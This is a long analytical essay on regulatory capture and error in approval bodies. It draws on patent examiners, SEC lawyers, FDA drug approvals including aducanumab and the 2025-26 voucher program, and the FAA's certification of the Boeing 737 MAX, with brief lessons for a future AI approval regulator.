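*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office to test whether individual examiners favor individual future employers, which state averages can't show. Many patent examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents for clients. The office assigns applications within each technical specialty more or less at random, so examiners can't simply pick out the good ones from a firm they like.

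Patent examiners who later moved to a law firm granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that hired them. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code, which suggests that they were trying to please possible employers where they hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left also favored firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up, but those who stayed at the patent office did not.

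These patents seem to have been worse, too. A patent granted to the examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. They also had broader scope, so examiners probably allowed claims that a neutral examiner would have refused or narrowed.

Granting a patent is a kind of approval, so this study is the closest of these to the work of an approval body. Officials should also be most tempted to approve wrongly in a case like this, because a bad patent imposes costs on competitors and customers but causes no visible injuries, and nobody is likely to trace it to a junior examiner. Although supervisors must review each decision, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisors' approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Favoritism should be weaker where several reviewers have to agree and a mistake could kill people. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't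 claim that examiners and firms made explicit deals, and they warn that banning examiners from moving to these firms could deter talented people from becoming examiners.

Career hopes can have the opposite effect, as shown by lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. About a third left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. If those who left had been currying favor, they should have been softer than their colleagues.

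SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers. They had more often referred cases for criminal prosecution or named chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft of *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. Defense firms want lawyers who can fight a case, and a government lawyer can best show that by fighting hard. The published version of the paper also reports some evidence of lawyers going easy, and Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

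The patent and SEC findings can be reconciled by looking at who might later hire the regulator. An SEC lawyer can be hard on one company and later work for a law firm that had nothing to do with the case, while a patent examiner who refuses an application annoys the firm that may be hiring. The same person could have both motives, and be strict with most applicants to build a reputation but gentle with the one or two that might offer a job.

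Reviewers at an AI approval body could easily be in the same position as patent examiners. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they would be both the body's main applicants and the reviewers' most likely future employers. But these companies might prefer to hire a reviewer who found a flaw that everyone else missed. Whether reviewers expect companies to reward skill or friendliness probably matters more than how many reviewers leave to work for them.

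### When firms want strict rules

Stigler is known as the founder of capture theory, though his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Many of the regulators he describes were extremely strict rather than lax. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Federal officials had used their power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though the amount of freight they carried grew enormously and companies kept applying for licenses.

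Stigler argued that an established industry usually gains more from keeping rivals out than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He proposed as a general rule that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. An agency that refuses newcomers on the industry's behalf is making false refusals, and anyone who measured capture by leniency would mistake it for an independent agency.

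Such rules pass more easily if they also have sincere supporters. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle called this an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", a reference to American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and they may well have been right about the harm from drinking.

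Support from firms that would profit from a rule doesn't prove that the rule is bad. If a large AI developer supports mandatory testing, it may want to keep out smaller competitors, or it may think its products are dangerous, or both. The details of a rule are better evidence of whether it is bad than the list of its supporters. For example, a requirement that applies only to the most capable models may not affect small competitors.

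A captured agency could also be lenient with established companies and strict with newcomers. Suppose an official uses the lenient weights (a = 0.2, b = 1) for established companies and the cautious ones (a = 1, b = 0.2) for newcomers. With H = 10B, the official approves an established company's product that has a 20% chance of doing harm, although the public would be better off without it. The official also rejects a newcomer's product that has a 5% chance of doing harm, although the public would benefit from it. The agency's overall approval rate could still look normal, so a researcher would have to compare how each group's products turned out to detect the problem.

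Regulation can favor small established firms over large ones. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler argued that political decisions take account of firms' political strength, which gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. He considered this typical of industries with many firms, so small firms may get less protection in an industry that has only a few. The small refiners were also already in business, and a company that didn't yet exist would have had no such influence.

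A regulator can also make more errors with some firms than with others without favoring any of them. Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), modeled approval as a game in which the firm influences what the regulator reviews. Large and small firms can afford different strategies, so the products they submit aren't directly comparable, and the agency's mistakes can differ between the two groups.

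A hypothetical case, separate from their model, shows how much error rates could differ between large and small firms. Suppose a bad product has a 10% chance of passing a review and a good one has an 80% chance. A small firm can afford to apply once, while a large firm can apply up to three times, with each review independent of the last. The large firm's bad products pass 27% of the time, compared with 10% for the small firm's. Its good products fail less than 1% of the time, compared with 20%. The agency applies the same standard to both firms, but it wrongly approves more of the large firm's bad products and wrongly refuses more of the small firm's good ones. Reviewers who remembered why a product failed the first time would approve fewer of the large firm's bad products, but they wouldn't help a small firm that had run out of money after one refusal.

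## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

Economists who predict overcaution rely mostly on one agency and one law. Under a 1938 statute, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling. Congress tightened these rules in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad.

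The 1962 amendments required companies to prove, with adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously they could sell a drug if the agency did not object. The agency gained control over testing too, because companies now had to submit their plans before giving an experimental drug to people. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. The effectiveness requirement addressed a different problem, that people were buying drugs that did nothing.

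### Peltzman's estimate

Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In the 1973 study that led him to conclude that the FDA did more harm than good, Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the 1962 amendments had caused. He fitted a statistical model to data from before 1962, relating the number of new drugs to the size of the market for them, and used it to predict how many there would have been without the amendments. The model predicted no such fall, so he attributed all of it to the amendments.

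Losing these drugs would matter little if most of them were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients stop buying a drug once they discover that it doesn't work. If the old system had let through many useless drugs, sales of the drugs it let through should have fallen relative to sales of drugs approved later. He found little sign of this. He then estimated how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs, and counted that as the loss.

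Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, lists Peltzman's results. He found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that didn't work, doubled the cost of developing a drug, and cost consumers $50 million a year by weakening price competition. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. Reason describes this as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman calculated it from drug spending, not from medical records.

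That method is the study's weakest point because it assumes that buyers can tell fairly quickly whether a drug works, which is hard when many patients would have recovered anyway. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades. If they couldn't identify ineffective drugs, Peltzman underestimated what the law saved and overvalued some of the drugs it kept out.

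Critics also doubted that the law had caused the whole fall. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) was among the early challenges to the study. Britain did not adopt a similar effectiveness rule in the 1960s, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold there, compared with about sixfold in the United States. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect and matches Peltzman's own figure for development costs, but it explains only part of the decline he blamed on the law.

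Officials were not receptive to studies like Peltzman's. In an essay republished by the Cato Institute, David Seidman described the reception of such studies among policy specialists as "exceedingly chilly".

### What Congress investigated

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, gave the best-known description of the pressure on the agency. In an October 1974 speech, he said he could not find one case in the FDA's history in which a congressional committee had investigated its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticizing its approvals had been too frequent to count.

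Schmidt had just been through such a hearing. In August 1974 John Nestor and several other FDA reviewers told Congress that they had come under pressure to approve drugs that had not been proved effective or had been shown to be unsafe, according to an oral history interview published by the FDA. Schmidt was therefore defending an agency accused of leniency, which gave him a reason to portray Congress as one-sided. But his claim was easy to check, and it supports the argument that officials expected more blame for approvals than for refusals. The reviewers' testimony complicates that argument because it suggests that their own managers were pushing for approvals, even if Congress gave the agency an incentive to be overcautious.

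### One threshold for every disease

Neither Peltzman's study nor Schmidt's remark shows which drugs the FDA treats too strictly. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, published the final version of the calculation that Tabarrok cited against the agency. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients to suffer from the disease, while approving an ineffective one exposes them to side effects without any benefit. They estimate these harms from national data on death and disability from each disease, then look for the trial size and statistical threshold that minimize the expected total harm.

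Whether an approval standard is too cautious or too lenient depends on the disease, as a simplified hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 drugs reach a final trial, 100 that work and 100 that don't. The usual threshold of 2.5% lets through an average of 2.5 useless drugs, and suppose it also rejects 20 good ones. Loosening the threshold to 28% lets through an average of 28 useless drugs but rejects only about 1.3 good ones. For a deadly disease, missing a good drug might do ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so loosening the threshold would cut the total harm from 202.5 units to about 41. For a mild disease, approving a useless drug might do five times as much harm as missing a good one, and the usual 2.5% would be almost exactly right.

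With real data, the final version put the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual threshold was still too strict for the deadlier disease and too permissive for the milder one.

The calculation applies only to the 2.5% threshold, and the FDA's actual decisions are more flexible. Since 1992, a formal process called accelerated approval has allowed the agency to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumor size, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The threshold is also too strict only if a reasonable number of the drugs tested work. If few do, loosening it mostly leads to the approval of more drugs that don't work.

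### Fees and deadlines

Congress also tried to speed up ordinary reviews in 1992, with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies agreed to pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to decide most applications by a deadline. Since 1997 the target has been 10 months for most drugs and six for those that offer an important advance. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

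The law gave officials a new reason to fear delay. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency could quickly lose money for it, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and might take years to appear. The Friedmans argued nearly the reverse, that delay is the error nobody notices. The fees might also make the agency friendlier to the companies that pay them, although a company can't take its application to a rival regulator, as American savings banks could.

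The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, but rushing might still lead to worse approvals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in 2008 by comparing drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the FDA later withdrew it or added a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

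FDA staff found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, though he said the agency had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap remained, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five errors matter.

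Drugs that are difficult to evaluate may also take longer to review, and may be more dangerous however careful the review. The 2012 study partly addresses this by comparing approvals near a deadline with approvals that took equally long but came before the deadlines existed. It again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines, and it associated those problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths. Evidence from the FDA's advisory meetings suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials decide on a drug's warnings and how to manage its risks.

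The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made similar criticisms of that study in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 paper, and the agency had an interest in the result. But their criticism of the data was specific, and whether deadlines caused harm remains unsettled.

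Even the corrected 2008 figures would not prove that the deadlines made the FDA too lenient. If rushing caused the entire gap, it led to about nine more drugs with serious safety problems in 13 years. Many drugs with black box warnings are still worth having, so not all nine would be false approvals. The deadlines also gave patients earlier access to a far larger number of drugs, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that they may have done more good than harm. The evidence that an agency responds to a visible penalty for delay is stronger than the evidence that it responds too much.

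### Aducanumab

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 is a stronger example of leniency. Its manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped both final trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved aducanumab anyway, using accelerated approval, because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. The advisers had not voted on whether that was a good enough reason, and three of them resigned. Ramachandran (2022), in testimony to a House committee, called amyloid clearance an "unvalidated" measure and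 pointed out that experts had warned of significant safety risks. Scans showed swelling or bleeding in the brain in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms from it.

After an investigation, two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year to July 2020, and that the agency had not properly recorded some of them. FDA and Biogen staff had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers, who therefore received no separate account of the evidence from the agency. The committees called the process "rife with irregularities" and also criticized Biogen for setting a price of $56,000 a year.

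Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Medicare's independent power to refuse coverage had limited the consequences of the FDA's approval.

It is less clear that the drug did more harm than good. Two later drugs that clear amyloid modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, so aducanumab might have had a small benefit too. But the FDA had to decide on the evidence available in 2021, which its advisers overwhelmingly considered inadequate. The case also meets several of the conditions under which the prediction of overcaution should fail. Well-organized groups asked for the drug on behalf of Alzheimer's patients, no good alternative existed, and a family could easily mistake a lack of benefit for the normal course of the disease.

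Biogen's intensive contact with the agency is some evidence of capture, but officials who sincerely believed that clearing amyloid would help patients might have behaved in much the same way. The joint document is harder to excuse, because it made it harder for the advisers to correct a mistake.

### Vouchers and reversals

In June 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a program intended to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. To receive one of its "national priority vouchers", a drug had to serve at least one of five goals. Some were medical, such as meeting a large unmet need, but others were economic, such as affordability or manufacturing in the United States.

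The program gave the White House something to offer drug companies. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reports that vouchers repeatedly accompanied President Trump's announcements of price cuts. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to lower the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies in time for the president's news conference. Lower prices are no reason to think a drug needs less scrutiny, even though they may well be good for patients.

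Eli Lilly then wanted the FDA to finish its initial check of the company's obesity pill in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and they agreed on two weeks. When reviewers objected that the application seemed to lack important data on the drug's chemistry, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound, according to one person involved. Senior leaders, rather than the scientists who had reviewed the data, voted on whether to approve drugs in the program. RAPS's *DIA* quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, calling the short timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

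George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug center, and Sara Brenner, the agency's second-in-command, declined to sign approvals under the program because they doubted it was legal. Diamond and Roubein report in *Top FDA drug regulator raises alarms about expediting approvals* that Tidmarsh's successor, Richard Pazdur, also questioned the legality and speed of Makary's plans. The agency delayed two of the drugs partly because of safety concerns, including a patient's death. Signing an approval exposes an official to investigations and lawsuits if the drug turns out badly, so the fear of blame that the Friedmans described still influenced officials. But the leadership eventually found another official to sign.

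McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 of which the FDA had approved by November 2026. Several reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Speed alone doesn't show that these were false approvals, and staff had chosen some of the early drugs because they would be easy to review. The FDA has issued no new vouchers since Makary resigned in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this.

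Over the same period, companies complained that the agency had become too strict. BioCentury's *FDA U-turns sow uncertainty, create mixed messaging in rare diseases* (2025) describes at least six cases in six months in which companies said the FDA had changed its requirements shortly before an expected approval. The best-known dispute concerned RP1, an engineered virus for treating advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. The FDA declined to approve it in July 2025 and again in April 2026.

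RP1 had shrunk or eliminated tumors in about a third of 140 patients, all of whom also took an approved drug, Opdivo. The trial had no comparison group, so the FDA could not tell how much of the improvement came from RP1. The manufacturer, Replimune, replied that giving patients Opdivo alone would have been unethical because such drugs had already stopped working for them. One cancer doctor thought RP1 could save up to 2,500 people a year. But in *FDA Blocked Melanoma Drug as Confusion Reigned Under Makary*, Allen (2026) also found specialists who considered the agency's objections legitimate. The company had also ignored repeated suggestions to change the trial.

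Less than three weeks after Makary left, the FDA agreed to look at RP1 again, and it approved the drug in August. Unless Replimune's new application contained much better evidence, either the April refusal or the August approval was a mistake. A larger trial with a comparison group may eventually show which. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) reports that by early June the agency had approved, revived or reopened at least seven treatments that had run into trouble under Makary. Vinay Prasad, a senior official under Makary, had often intervened in decisions that lower-ranking staff would normally make.

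In Axios' *The FDA's industry-friendly about-face* (2026), the head of a gene therapy trade group calls the reversals "a breath of fresh air", while an FDA spokesperson says the agency's scientific standards have not changed. Industry praise is weak evidence that a regulator has become lax, since companies would also welcome the correction of false refusals. But so many different outcomes in so short a time are hard to explain if the standards stayed constant. At least four people headed the drug center between November 2025 and June 2026.

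Politicians also intervened directly. Allen reports that senior officials held back or pushed through some drugs at the request of Trump or the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., against the advice of the agency's professionals. Makary lost support in the administration partly because he hesitated to approve flavored vapes and allowed a generic version of an abortion drug. In November 2026, the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton to replace him, partly because of similar disputes, as Gardner (2026) reports in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*. A commissioner under such pressure may worry more about which senators and campaigners care about a product than about whether it is safe.

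### The direction of the FDA's errors

The evidence of overcaution is strongest for the three decades after 1962. Reviews were slow, officials had little to fear from delay, and even on a skeptical reading of the British comparison, the amendments caused a large loss of research. The evidence is also fairly strong today for deadly diseases with no good treatment, whenever reviewers hold drugs to the usual statistical standard.

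The FDA has not always been too cautious. It became much faster once Congress introduced a visible penalty for delay. It also approved aducanumab on evidence that nearly all its advisers rejected.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit neither prediction well. The same leadership rushed drugs whose makers had struck deals with the president and blocked others over the design of their trials. Those decisions might look moderate on average, but patients could have been harmed by both kinds of error. Such an agency also gives companies a reason to spend money on political access that might otherwise have gone to a better trial.

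## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a flaw that led to two crashes and 346 deaths, and it let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. If officials mainly fear blame for harm they allowed, the FAA should be one of the most cautious regulators in the United States, because a plane crash is about as visible as harm from an approved product can be, and investigators soon ask who approved the design.

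### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer needs three kinds of permission from the FAA. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. To get a type certificate, the company prepares plans for meeting each rule, then runs analyses and tests to show that the design complies. The FAA must find that the design complies before it issues the certificate.

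FAA staff make only a minority of these findings. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees, called designees, to act on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to apply the rules as an FAA engineer would. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. The current program began in 2005 and was fully in place in 2009. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

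Delegation saves the government money and lets companies avoid waiting for a small number of officials. It also draws on the people who understand an aircraft best, who usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA was meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and review anything new or critical to safety itself. To do that, the agency has to recognize which features are risky, but the company has most of the information needed to judge the risk.

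Before 2018 the system appeared to work extremely well. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, in roughly 90 million flights. Worldwide, airliners had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators.

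This record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers safe, and most of the airliners in service were designed before the 2005 program. Boeing developed its 787 under the program, and the FAA grounded it for three and a half months in 2013 after two battery fires, in which nobody died. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA hadn't noticed. The House committee thinks the good overall record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

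### An old design and a two-hour course

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. When a company modifies an approved design, the FAA mainly examines the changes and the parts they affect, and the rest often only has to meet older rules. This avoids a lot of pointless work, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the process did not adequately address how changes add up and interact.

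The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system that helps pilots prioritize warnings when several go off at once. Such systems had been common on new aircraft designs since 1982, but Boeing argued that adding one to the 737 would be impractical and too expensive.

Keeping the MAX similar to earlier 737s also saved airlines money on training. If the FAA considered the differences minor, experienced 737 pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. If it required simulator training, Boeing would have to cut the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200, so the FAA's decision was worth at least $200 million to Boeing on that contract alone.

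In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need simulator training, although the FAA was still questioning this and did not provisionally agree until August 2016. The agency estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told colleagues that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator.

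### How a minor feature became dangerous

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in certain extreme maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

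Boeing had built a safer version of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, pushed the nose down only once each time it activated, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, and at least four designees knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

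The following year, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. They worried that calling it a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to call it an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing gave the FAA some information about MCAS. But the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that, because of this description, FAA engineers did not review the software in detail.

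At that point, MCAS was meant to work only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found a handling problem at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The company did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

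A few hours after Boeing managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw it operate during flight tests. But the company had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents. Some FAA staff could therefore have known that MCAS had changed while those judging its safety still relied on the old description.

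Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, which needed corrections, then let Boeing's designees approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

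Designees had already raised the right concern. One asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Another asked about faulty readings in June 2016 and was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately. Delegation had given the review to people with the expertise to spot the problem, but they had no duty to report their doubts to the FAA, and they did not. A regulator that relied on privately paid auditors to review AI models would need to require them to report such doubts to it.

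### Between the crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be traveling in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches. The same aircraft took off with a different crew the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

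Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a stabilizer that moved on its own. The agency had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, when some of them asked about it.

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a change to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

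The estimate was a weaker reason to ground the MAX than it sounds, because most of those crashes would have happened long after the fix was due. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the projected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, about 350 aircraft flying for seven months would have a 2% chance of another crash. At about 190 deaths per crash, that is an average of four deaths. An official could reasonably have doubted whether that justified grounding the whole fleet.

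However, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in 10 failed, the chance of another crash before the fix would be nearly 20%. Two crews had already faced the fault. One crashed, and the other needed help from a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, and two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they hardly supported the one-in-100 figure. Boeing's simulator test would have given the FAA another reason for doubt if the agency had known about it.

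The agency also had less disruptive options than a grounding. It could have named MCAS in its order, or required every MAX pilot to practice the failure in a simulator. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. When they asked whether learning about the single sensor and the redesign had raised serious concerns for him, he said it had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

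On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

### Capture or missing information

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

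Some evidence points to capture in the strict sense, where industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the agency's certification staff said there was too much outside influence and that it affected safety. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

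Manufacturers also influenced Congress, lobbying for provisions in an October 2018 law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. The law took effect only weeks before the first crash, too late to affect the MAX's approval.

Boeing's secrecy is harder to reconcile with capture. A company that expected its regulator to approve anything would have little reason to play down a new system. The employees who planned how to describe MCAS evidently thought FAA engineers might ask for more work if they understood it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, also thought that FAA technical staff would probably have asked for a special review if they had been fully aware of the details. That review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

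A shortage of expertise is another explanation. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. Delegation may have made this worse, since engineers who rarely review a system in depth have fewer chances to learn about it. But more engineers might not have solved the problem, because Boeing's information went to separate groups inside the FAA and nobody put it together.

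*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, also emphasizes communication. It found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. On this evidence, missing information explains the 2017 approval better than regulatory capture does. Boeing caused much of the information gap, and delegation made it easier for the gap to persist.

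By early 2019 the FAA had the main facts about MCAS, but it let the MAX keep flying, deferring to Boeing's view that pilots could cope. The FAA had known since soon after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. In December 2018 Boeing told the agency that the company had not repeated its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS. An FAA review in early 2019 still found no violation of the rules.

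Industry influence could have contributed to that deference. Bahrami had worked for the aerospace industry's trade association from 2013 to 2017, between two periods at the FAA. But he had spent more than 20 years at the agency before that, and relying on pilots to handle failures was a long-standing principle of aircraft design.

The FAA's reluctance to reverse its approval is at least as plausible an explanation, since withdrawal would have looked like admitting an error, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval. In late 2018, an FAA official could hope that a software update would solve the problem without such an admission. That motive would make even an agency that was cautious before approval lax afterward, and a company could benefit from it without capturing the agency.

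### The FAA takes back control

The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. Boeing had told American pilots in November 2018 that a software fix might take about six weeks. In its review of the MAX's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event. The agency also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid that requirement but recommended the training itself in January 2020.

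Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the act created penalties for managers who pressure them. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating certain critical findings.

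These provisions address the failures in the MAX's approval quite closely. The DOT Office of Inspector General was still not satisfied two months later, concluding that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). It doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably detect the next serious problem among Boeing's designees.

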